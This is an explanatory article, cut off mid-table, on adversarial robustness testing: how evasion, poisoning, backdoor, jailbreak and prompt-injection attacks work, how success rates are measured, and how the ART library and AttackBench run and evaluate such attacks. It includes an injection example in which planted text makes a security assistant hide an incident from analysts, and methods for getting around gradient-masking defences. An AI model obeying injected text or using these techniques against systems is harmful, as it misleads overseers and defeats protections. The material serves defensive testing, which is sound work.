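# Adversarial robustness testing toolkits and their use in continuous security validation

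## What these tools test and what continuous validation means

Adversarial robustness testing toolkits are programs that attack a machine-learning model to measure how easily someone could fool or corrupt it. Some are libraries of attack algorithms for engineers and researchers. Others are scanners that send many hostile prompts to a chatbot and count the bad answers. Continuous security validation means running such attacks repeatedly over the life of a system, because the model, its data and the known attacks all change after launch. The practice borrows from software engineering, where an automated pipeline tests each code change before release, and from penetration testing, where specialists try to break into a computer system and report how they did it.

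### Altered inputs and corrupted training data

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Road signs are the textbook example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that a vision model mistook for speed-limit signs and describes researchers who fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. In digital images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the paper on an open-source library of such attacks, calls an attack untargeted if any wrong answer will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

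A poisoning attack comes earlier, in the training data. If a company trains a spam filter on emails its users have sorted, an attacker can slip in advertisements labeled "not spam", and the filter learns to let similar ones through. An attacker may need to mislabel a large share of the data to ruin a model's overall performance, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, the damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a hidden rule that the model learns from poisoned data and follows only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first such attack, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained model then assigned that class to any image with the patch, and a test on images without the patch would not have revealed the backdoor.

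The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also covers extraction attacks, which copy a model or its details by querying it, and inference attacks, which recover private information about the training data.

Forms of evasion specific to language models include jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get an answer that the developer meant to block. Prompt injection usually comes from a third party, who diverts the model from its user's task by hiding instructions in text it will read, such as a web page or an email. This works because the model receives instructions and material through the same channel, as text. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security team. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later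 retrieves, causing it to give a serious incident a low priority, so the incident never reaches a human analyst. A conventional penetration test could miss this attack because it doesn't involve stealing a password or breaking into a server.

### Threat models, access and budgets

Whether an attack is worth testing depends on who might carry it out. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the road sign example, the attacker might want cars to see a speed limit, know nothing about the software inside them, and be able to add stickers but not touch the camera. Allahbakhsh and colleagues include an explicit threat model in their definition of a successful attack. They count a harmful answer only if an attacker had a feasible way to cause it and it defeats something the system is there to do. A chatbot's wrong date doesn't count if the chatbot made the error by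 itself.

Attackers have one of two main levels of knowledge about the model. White-box attackers can see its parameters and gradients. The gradients show which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error, and a computer can follow them step by step. Black-box attackers see only the model's outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who also receive the model's score for each possible answer from those who receive only the answer.

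Attackers with only black-box access to a model can still estimate its gradient from repeated queries. They can also train a stand-in model, attack that with full access and use the result against the original. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Testers still use white-box attacks where they can, because these come closer to the worst case.

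What the attacker can change also needs a limit, since anyone can make a classifier misread a stop sign by painting it over. For images the limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the test allows any x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where the subscript p names the norm, the way of measuring the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm looks at the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ₂ norm at the ordinary geometric length of the whole change. A common setting is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which means that no colour value in the image may move by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

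Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) attacked seven published image classifiers with that budget. The most robust of them misclassified about 10% of ordinary images and 37% of attacked ones, so its robust accuracy was 63%. This figure is best read as an upper bound, because a stronger attack might find harmful changes that this one missed. It also means little unless the budget is reported with it, and attacks that use a sticker or a sentence have no obvious ε.

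### The four parts of an attack test

Every attack test needs a target, an attack, an evaluator that determines whether the attack succeeded, and a metric that summarizes the results of many attempts as a number.

All four are fairly clear-cut for an image classifier. The target is the trained network plus any step that resizes or cleans the image beforehand. The attack searches within the budget for a version of each test image that the network misclassifies. The evaluator compares the network's label with the correct one in a line of code. The measure is robust accuracy.

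For a bank's customer-service chatbot, the target is the language model plus its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its settings, and whatever documents and tools it can reach. The attack is a set of prompts, which have to suit the bank. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that prompts from outside an application's field can give a misleading score. There is no answer key, so the evaluator has to be a person, a search for telltale phrases, or a second language model that grades the replies. The measure is usually the attack success rate.

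That rate can mean several things. Even for the image classifier above, it could be 37%, if it counts every attacked image that the model misreads, or about 29%, if it leaves out the images that the model misread anyway. For chatbots the spread is much wider, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who had reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for an established one. The established method got one answer per harmful request. The new one got 392, and Huang and colleagues scored only the most promising. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then the chance of at least one success in K tries is

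1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

and for p = 1% and K = 392 this comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 requests from another study and put them to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a very random setting and with no jailbreak at all. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88%, with a slightly different evaluator.

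The share of goals reached in many tries better describes an attacker who can try repeatedly, while the share of attempts that succeed better describes one who gets a single chance. The two numbers are not comparable, and a success rate is close to meaningless without the number of tries.

The evaluator adds errors of its own. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the evaluator recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average the test then reports

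TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the evaluator judges about 80% of the answers from each correctly. The reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the evaluator misses more successes than it falsely reports for the first system and does the reverse for the second. The problem grows when real successes are rare, as they should be in a well-defended product. If the true success rate were 1%, an evaluator with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would report almost 6%, and about five of every six reported successes would be false alarms.

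### Why a test before launch goes out of date

Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and they recommend continuing to evaluate it after deployment. The result can become outdated in at least four ways.

Retraining is perhaps the least obvious reason to retest, since the new model usually scores better than the old one. Angioni and colleagues simulated updates by replacing each of their seven classifiers with each of the others. Even when the replacement was more robust overall, roughly 2% to 6% of the test images went from safe to attackable. In one such update, the share of images open to attack fell slightly, from 41.55% to 40.65%, while 6.3% of all images became attackable. About 7.2% must therefore have become safe, but the overall share reflects only the small net change. Routine retraining of one model might well shift fewer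 images, since the seven models differed in design and training method, but an improved average is still no reason to skip the test.

A chatbot can change without any retraining by its operator, for example when someone edits its system prompt or gives it a new tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system that passes its tests at deployment may fail them after a model upgrade. *AI Assurance* (2026) adds that a system can pass one day and fail the next because the provider updated the underlying model without announcing it.

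New data can expose a system to new attacks after release. If the bank connects its chatbot to a folder of customer emails, anyone who can send an email can attempt a prompt injection. Systems that keep learning from their users are also exposed to poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases. Users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay through conversation in 2016, and the company took it down after less than a day. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, so that the malware service VirusTotal misclassified it. All of these attackers relied on the model's continuous updates after release, so a test before launch could not have examined the data they used, which did not yet exist.

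Finally, attacks improve even when the system stays the same. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of them. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts for a specific defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original evaluations had mostly relied on weak automated attacks or on static tests, which use fixed sets of attack inputs written without knowledge of the system being tested.

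Official guidance has begun to reflect some of this. In January 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. According to the law firm Ashurst's summary, the code recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it before it goes live. This covers updates a developer knows about but helps less with unannounced changes.

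### Three tiers of testing

Running every attack after every change would be thorough but impractical. The procedure with 392 answers per request needs 39,200 answers for a set of 100 requests, which is too many to wait for after correcting a typo in a prompt. But if an attack works once in a hundred tries, a shorter test that tries it 50 times will miss it about 60% of the time. A workable programme therefore splits the tests into tiers. The durations below are typical orders of magnitude and vary with the system and the budget.

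| Tier | Trigger | Duration | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-change tests | A change to the model, prompt, data or code | Minutes | Catch known weaknesses that have come back, before release |
| Scheduled tests | The calendar, whether or not anything changed | Hours | Run larger and slower attacks; notice silent updates and try newly published attacks |
| Red-team exercise | A planned date, often before a major launch | Days to weeks | Let people search for weaknesses that no existing test covers |

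Per-change tests are the tier closest to ordinary software practice. In the scheme of *AI Assurance*, any change to the code, model version or prompt triggers the tests, and rules called gates stop a release when a result crosses a set limit. These tests have to be quick and repeatable, so they are mostly static. Scheduled tests use the same tooling with more attempts and more techniques. People lead red-team exercises, usually with tools, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into automated tests.

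People use "continuous validation" to mean different things. In *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, it mainly means ongoing red teaming whose findings go back into the test suite. A vendor could use it to mean a nightly scan, so it helps to ask which tier someone has in mind.

### Four meanings of coverage

People use "coverage" to mean the share of threats that tests address, attack techniques they try, parts of the system they reach, or actual weaknesses they find. High coverage of one does not guarantee high coverage of the others.

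Threats are the easiest thing to mark as covered without testing them adequately. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts from a published test set meant to check whether chatbots break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Only one would clearly have led to a violation if the chatbot had complied. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

Techniques are a better guide if they resemble what attackers do. In a study cited by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, and none of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. A suite with dozens of gradient-based attacks but none of these tricks would not have tested for what the attackers did.

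It also matters whether the attacks adapt to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest static and the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. With the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, since the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 selected as vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often.

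An invented example shows how much the four figures can differ. Suppose the bank's security team lists ten threats to its chatbot and writes at least one test for nine of them. The tests use 4 of the 20 attack techniques the team knows, and each test consists of a fixed prompt entered in the chat window. The chatbot also takes in uploaded files, help pages, account data from a tool, and notes from earlier conversations, so the tests cover one of five channels. Suppose also that the system has ten real weaknesses. Eight of them need a planted document or a manipulated tool result, which the suite never supplies. The other two can be reached through the chat window, but one appears only after several turns of role-play, so the suite finds just one of the ten.

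| Meaning of coverage | Reached | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Threats addressed | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Techniques tried | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| System parts reached | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Weaknesses found | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The team could truthfully report 90% coverage, but it could not report the 10%, because nobody knows how many weaknesses a real system has. The first three figures have known denominators, but the team has to estimate the fourth, for instance by planting weaknesses and counting how many the tests catch.

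Repeating the tests helps but may not close the gap. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical study of attackers and defenders, shows that when a system's attack surface keeps growing, a defender may eventually be protected against each attack and still never have complete coverage on any day. For example, if two new attacks appear every week and the team fixes only the oldest remaining one each week, it will eventually fix every attack, but after a year it will have fixed 52 while another 52 still work.

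## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: testing a model for evasion

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free Python library of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. IBM released it in April 2018. At first it worked only with neural networks built in TensorFlow or Keras, two frameworks for building and training models. IBM intended it mainly for image recognition, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source library for improving security of AI systems*. Muppidi (2018), who presented the library for IBM, complained that some existing defences were too specific to one platform. Version 1.0 added support for other kinds of model, such as decision trees. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* reported in 2020 that version 1.4 was the first to cover evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference together. IBM gave the project to the Linux Foundation in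 summer 2020, and the foundation's AI branch, LF AI & Data, counted 343 contributors by December 2021.

Release 1.20.0 added newer versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. It also dropped support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, according to the notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists frameworks including TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and scikit-learn, and data types including images, tables, audio and video. In June 2026, when 1.20.1 was the newest release, the front page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation still listed MXNet and TensorFlow 1, but anyone with a model in either needs an older release.

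### One wrapper for many frameworks

An attack needs the model's predictions, and a white-box attack also needs its gradients. TensorFlow and PyTorch provide these through different functions, so ART wraps the model in an object called an estimator. The engineer gives the estimator a trained model, the range of valid input values and any preprocessing steps. The estimator then provides the same two functions for every framework, one for predictions and one for gradients. Each attack uses only those functions, so the same attack code can run on both PyTorch and TensorFlow models.

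The type of model limits the choice of attacks. A neural network has gradients, so nearly every attack in the library works on it. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, has no gradients, so the tester has to use black-box attacks. For a model behind a web service, the engineer can write a short function that sends an input and returns the model's answer, and ART will wrap that function.

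The attack covers only what is inside the wrapper. Suppose a phone app crops and compresses each photo before passing it to a classifier. If the engineer wraps only the classifier, the test skips those steps and doesn't measure the system people use.

### From clean accuracy to robust accuracy

A basic test takes few lines of code. The engineer wraps the model, runs it on the test images and records the share it classifies correctly, called the clean accuracy. An attack then produces an altered copy of every image, and the engineer runs the model on the copies. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, a practitioner's blog, demonstrates the procedure by trying to get a picture of a plush bunny misclassified as a husky. HEART's *Projected Gradient Descent*, a guide from an extension of ART for test teams, recommends comparing the model's performance before and after the attack and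 gives examples of the memory and time needed.

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after an attack can overstate its robustness. Unless the tester supplies the correct labels, ART's main gradient attacks push each image away from the model's own prediction. This default avoids "label leaking", in which an attack that uses the correct label reveals it through the change it makes to the image. But if the model's original prediction was wrong, the attack may push the image into the correct class. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and 540 of those are still classified correctly after the attack. If the attack accidentally corrects 20 of the other 100, counting all correct predictions gives a robust accuracy of 56%. The true figure for this attack is 54%, because an attacker could have left those 20 images alone. Counting only the images that the model classifies correctly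 both times avoids this error.

ART also measures empirical robustness, the average size of the changes that fooled the model relative to the size of the original images. Nicolae and colleagues define it over successful attacks only, which can make it misleading. For example, an attack might fool one model on all 100 images with an average change of 5%, and another model on only one image with a change of 2%. The second model would score worse even though it resisted 99 attacks. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget doesn't have this problem.

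### Following the gradient

The fast gradient method makes a single move:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

Here L is the loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the label y. Its gradient ∇ₓL contains a slope for every colour value in the image, and a positive slope means that raising the value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value with a nonzero slope moves up or down by exactly ε. Clipping then sets any value outside the legal range to the nearest limit. For a targeted attack, y is the class the attacker wants, and the method subtracts the second term instead of adding it.

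This version suits the ℓ∞ norm, because once one pixel has moved by ε, moving all the others by ε costs nothing more.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))))

The step size is α, and the projection Π brings the image back inside the budget around the original x whenever a step leaves it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Π clips each value to within ε of its original value.

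Take an image with only two pixels, a and b, and a classifier that computes the score

2a − b − 0.5

and answers "stop sign" if the score is zero or more. The image is (0.6, 0.4), the budget ε is 0.12 in the ℓ∞ norm and the step size is 0.05. The score rises with a and falls with b, so the attacker lowers a and raises b.

| Step | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
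| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.06 |

The third step would have reached (0.45, 0.55), but that is 0.15 from the start in each pixel, which is over the limit, so the projection brings it back to (0.48, 0.52). The score is now negative, so the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign. If the tester had allowed only two steps, the attack would have ended with a score of exactly zero and the test would have recorded the image as robust.

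The fast gradient method would have reached (0.48, 0.52) in one step, because the slopes of this score are the same everywhere. In a real network the slopes vary, and the reason for taking many short steps is that a single long one can follow a direction that was right only at the start.

The effect of a given ε also depends on the norm. With the same ε of 0.12 in the ℓ₂ norm, an attacker can lower the score by at most 0.12 × √5, or about 0.27. The score would still be at least 0.03, so the model would still classify the input as a stop sign.

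The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation gives these settings for PGD:

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| eps | The budget ε | 0.3 |
| eps_step | The step size α | 0.1 |
| max_iter | The largest number of steps | 100 |
| num_random_init | The number of random starting points inside the budget; 0 means starting from the original image | 0 |

The fast gradient method has the same eps, but uses eps_step only when the tester asks for the smallest change that works. It then tries a budget of one eps_step, then two, and so on up to eps.

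These defaults are a poor choice for many tests. On images with values from 0 to 1, an eps of 0.3 is almost ten times the common budget of 8/255. If the tester lowers eps to 8/255 but forgets eps_step, each step is three times the budget, and the attack jumps between the edges of the allowed range instead of searching inside it. The opposite mistake is to enter 8/255 for images with values from 0 to 255. The attack can then change each value by at most about 0.03 of a brightness step, so the model looks almost perfectly robust.

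Random starting points help because a search from the original image can get stuck. ART used to keep only the results from the most successful start, but since version 1.5.0 it has combined the successes from all of them, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.5.0*. If one start fools 30 of 100 images and a second fools 25, including 15 that the first missed, the old version would report 30 successes and the new one would report 45 for the same model. Nicolae and colleagues ask users to publish ART's version number with their results, and a team that tracks robust accuracy over time should rerun its old model after upgrading the library. Errors in attack code can also change results.

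The computation an attack requires determines where it fits in a test programme. The fast gradient method needs one gradient per image, so it can run after every change to the model. PGD with 100 steps and 10 starting points needs up to 1,000 gradients per image, or up to 10 million for a set of 10,000 images, so it is better suited to scheduled tests.

### Attackers without gradients, and attackers with stickers

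HopSkipJump is a black-box attack that needs only the model's final answer. It starts with a picture the model gets wrong, which can be random noise, and searches between this picture and the original until it finds the boundary where the answer changes. It then queries the model with many slightly altered copies of the picture at that boundary, and estimates which way the boundary faces from which copies fall on each side. It takes a step in that direction and searches back toward the original. Each round should end with a wrongly classified picture that looks a little more like the original.

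HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and has no eps setting, so the tester has to check afterwards which of the resulting images fall within the budget. A full run also takes at least 5,000 queries per image, because ART's defaults allow 50 rounds and start with 100 queries for each estimate of direction.

This attack is the right test if real attackers can send inputs and see only a label. It is also useful for models without gradients and for checking a white-box result that looks too good. If attackers can also see the model's probabilities, a method that uses them, such as ART's Square attack, is a better choice.

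ART's adversarial patch attack represents someone who can put a sticker on a road sign but can't alter the camera's image, a case the previous two kinds of attack don't cover. The patch is a small picture designed to make the model misclassify any scene that contains it. The attack pastes the patch into many training images at different places, sizes and angles, and uses gradients to adjust its colours so that it works in as many of them as possible. By default, the attack takes 500 steps and rotates the patch by up to 22.5 degrees. The patch can be any colour, so the limits on the attacker are the patch's size and position, and a test report should state both.

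The patch attack needs the model's gradients, even though its threat model is physical. ART also has GRAPHITE, a sticker attack whose black-box version needs only the predicted class. This version fits the attacker in the previous section's road sign example, who knew nothing about the cars' software. All of these tests add the sticker to images digitally and only approximate the effects of distance, angle and lighting, so a team that depends on the result should also print the sticker and photograph it.

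Images are easier to attack than malware because each pixel is a number that an attacker can change slightly without changing the others. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *URET* that a malware detector first turns a file into features, such as its length and the libraries it imports, and that gradients can't pass back through that step. An attack may therefore find a set of features that fools the model but that no working program has.

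ART lists a few attacks for malware and tabular data, but Eykholt and colleagues wrote that it did not support custom rules about which inputs are valid. A robust accuracy measured with ART on loan applications could therefore be based on impossible inputs, such as applicants with a negative age. Training on such inputs may help very little. In one experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, a model classified 19% of realistic attacks correctly. After training on attacks made with an image-style method, it classified 29% correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 92% to 82%. Their own toolkit, URET, instead searches for a sequence of permitted edits to the file itself.

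### Defences that hide the gradient

ART includes defences as well as attacks, so a team can add a defence and repeat the test. Adversarial training mixes attacked images into the training data, by default as half of every batch. Detectors try to recognise attacked inputs when they arrive. Preprocessing defences clean the input before the model receives it, for instance by JPEG compression, blurring, or feature squeezing, which rounds colour values to fewer levels. ART also has tools against poisoned training data.

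Preprocessing is attractive because it requires no retraining, and HEART's guide includes image compression and smoothing among its suggested remedies for PGD. But these defences can produce impressive test results without protecting the model.

Feature squeezing shows how. With b bits per colour value, Nicolae and colleagues define it as

q(x) = ⌊x · (2ᵇ − 1)⌋ / (2ᵇ − 1)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With b = 3, each pixel in the two-pixel image drops to the nearest multiple of 1/7 below it. The image (0.6, 0.4) becomes (4/7, 2/7), and its score rises slightly, from 0.30 to 0.36. A gradient attack now asks how the score changes if a moves by a tiny amount. It doesn't change at all, since a still rounds to 4/7. Every slope is zero, PGD stays where it started, and the test reports a robust image.

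Yet the defence has only removed the information the attacker used to choose how to change each pixel, and the image is now easier to attack. If a drops to 0.57 and b rises to 0.43, both round to 3/7 and the score is −0.07. A change of 0.03 per pixel therefore fools the defended classifier, while the undefended one required a change of more than 0.10.

Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Eykholt and colleagues recount that many early defences depended on it and appeared very effective until Athalye and others showed that attackers could get around them by approximating the gradient. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues likewise wrote in 2022 that many defences had given a false sense of robustness by making gradient attacks fail, and that more rigorous evaluations then broke them.

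The attacker can approximate the gradient of a rounding step by running the real defence in the forward pass and treating it as if it left the image unchanged in the backward pass. For the two-pixel image, this recovers the slopes 2 and −1, and the attack succeeds on its first step of 0.05. ART has done this by default since version 1.5.0 for preprocessing defences that it cannot differentiate. If the defence picks a random transformation each time, ART can average the gradient over many transformations.

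The default works only if the engineer registers the defence with the estimator. If the engineer instead attacks the bare network and applies JPEG compression to the finished images afterwards, the test simulates an attacker who doesn't know about the compression. The default also doesn't handle rounding inside the network, because ART then treats the zero gradients as genuine. Finally, the default assumes that the defence changes nothing, which is a crude approximation for a defence that rebuilds the whole image, so the tester may have to supply a better one.

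ART can help detect gradient masking by drawing a security curve, which plots a model's accuracy under PGD as ε grows. At a large enough ε, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so if the model still does well there, PGD is probably failing to find adversarial examples that exist. A black-box attack that succeeds where a white-box attack failed also suggests masking, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

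### AutoAttack and current practice

Masking can also happen by accident. Suppose a network gives three classes the raw scores 10, 6 and 2, and someone multiplies all its scores by 100. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But its confidence in the top class is so close to 100% that the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds the remainder to zero. The gradient of the usual loss is then zero, so PGD finds no adversarial examples.

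AutoAttack, published in 2020, deals with this by running a fixed set of different attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail. ART's default set has five members:

- PGD
- Auto-PGD with the usual loss, which adjusts its own step size, so a badly chosen one does less harm
- Auto-PGD with a loss built from ratios of score differences
- DeepFool, which heads for the nearest boundary between classes
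- Square, a black-box attack that changes square regions at random and keeps the changes that help

The ratio loss solves the problem of the multiplied scores by dividing the top class's lead over the second class by its lead over the third. For scores of 10, 6 and 2, this ratio is 4/8. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives 400/800, which is the same value, so the attack still has a gradient to follow. The Square attack uses no gradients and can succeed even if they are all zero.

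Combining the results for each image also makes the test stricter. If one attack fools 30 of 100 images, another fools 25, and together they fool 40 different ones, the robust accuracy is 60%, although neither attack alone brought it below 70%. ART's set includes DeepFool where the original AutoAttack used an attack called FAB, so a team comparing its model with published figures should check which set produced them.

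AutoAttack cannot adapt its attacks to a product's detector or unusual image compression. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues, though aimed at language models, show how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. AutoAttack is a sensible minimum, but the tester should add at least one attack written for the defence being tested.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists fragmented test protocols, undetected gradient masking and testing in only one norm among the field's current problems. The review covers nine papers, too few to show how common each problem is, but fragmented protocols and gradient masking were already familiar complaints years earlier. Testing in a second norm is simple in ART because one AutoAttack setting selects ℓ∞, ℓ₂ or ℓ₁. Scheduled tests also need updating as the library changes. The notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* list two more evasion attacks and a new detector.

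### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Suppose a model classifies 54% of 1,000 test images correctly after AutoAttack, with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Its robust accuracy is then at most 54% for those images, that norm and that ε. The result gives little information about larger changes and none about attacks that use stickers. As an estimate for new images of the same kind, the 54% also has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

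A release gate based on such a figure is therefore reliable only when it rejects a model. If the gate requires at least 60%, this model fails, whatever attacks appear later. A model that scores 65% passes, but a stronger attack could later bring its score below 60%.

Certification works from the other side. Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe it as giving a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any attack, under stated conditions. For the same model, images, norm and ε,

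certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

One method, interval bounds, follows the whole range of permitted inputs through the model. With ε = 0.08, pixel a in the earlier example can be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.68 and b from 0.32 to 0.48. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.52 − 0.48 − 0.5 = 0.06. This is above zero, so no attack within the budget, known or unknown, can succeed. In a deep network the ranges tend to widen with every layer, so the method fails to certify many images that are safe. An ART notebook on nbviewer certifies small greyscale images for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, about a third of the common budget of 8/255.

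Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, then no change with an ℓ₂ length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The tester can only estimate p from a sample and has to use a cautious value. ART by default accepts a 0.1% chance that its value is too high. With σ = 0.25 and every sampled copy getting the same answer, the certified radius is about 0.38 after 100 copies, 0.62 after 1,000 and 0.80 after 10,000. The extra radius comes entirely from more computing, which is why researchers are still working on the estimate itself, as in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified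 Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

ART's documentation also describes a score called CLEVER, which estimates the smallest change to an image that could fool a model. The estimate relies on slopes of the model's output sampled near the image, and it can be too high if the sample misses the steepest one. The score therefore doesn't certify that the model will withstand smaller changes.

Certificates tend to cover small changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved an accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes with an ℓ₂ length below 127/255, or about 0.5. Changing every colour value of a typical ImageNet picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ length of about 12. This is far outside the guarantee, so the certified accuracy and an ordinary ℓ∞ test result can't serve as lower and upper bounds on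 the same robust accuracy. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of each photo. A company that ships the original network because smoothing is too slow has no guarantee.

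## AttackBench: how an attack's code changes the result

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the bound too high to be useful. An attack can be weak because of its algorithm or its code. Two libraries may offer an attack under the same name with different default settings, and one version may have a bug. In *AttackBench* (2025), Cinà, Rony and colleagues measured how much this matters for image classifiers. They collected the available implementations of 20 gradient attacks from six libraries (ART, CleverHans, DeepRobust, Foolbox, TorchAttacks and Adversarial Library, or AdvLib) and from code published by the attacks' inventors. There were 102 implementations, counting each norm separately.

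### The same query budget for every attack

Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks against five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and four for ImageNet. Each group had one undefended model and several defended ones. They included a CIFAR-10 model with gradient masking to see which attacks could work against it. They used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures.

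Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. A forward pass computes the model's answer and a backward pass computes the gradient, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. The benchmark uses a wrapper around the model to count passes, stops the attack at the limit and keeps the smallest successful change found by then. Many libraries instead return the last image the attack tried, even if an earlier one was better. Cinà and colleagues left nearly all other settings at their defaults.

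Some of the attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, while others, such as PGD, look for any change within a given ε that does so. To compare the two kinds, the benchmark runs each fixed-ε attack repeatedly with different values of ε. According to the extended version of the paper, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), the search starts at ε = 1/255 for the ℓ∞ norm and at ε = 10 for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all colour values. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one ε that works and one that doesn't, it narrows the gap between them. The search consists of ten runs, which share the 2,000 passes.

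### The security evaluation curve and the optimality score

For each image, the benchmark records the size of the smallest change that a given attack used to fool the model. It uses these sizes to plot a security evaluation curve, which shows robust accuracy at every ε, as ART's security curve does. A stronger attack produces a lower curve.

Nobody knows how low the curve could go, because finding the true smallest change for a large network is too hard. Cinà and colleagues therefore built a reference from all the attacks together. For each image, they took the smallest change that any of the attacks had found. The optimality score compares an attack with this reference:

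optimality = (ρ₀ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ₀ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's own curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the area under the reference curve. An attack scores 100% if it matches the reference on every image and 0% if it finds no adversarial examples within ε₀.

As an invented example, suppose that a model classifies four images correctly and that two attacks need these changes to fool it:

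| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

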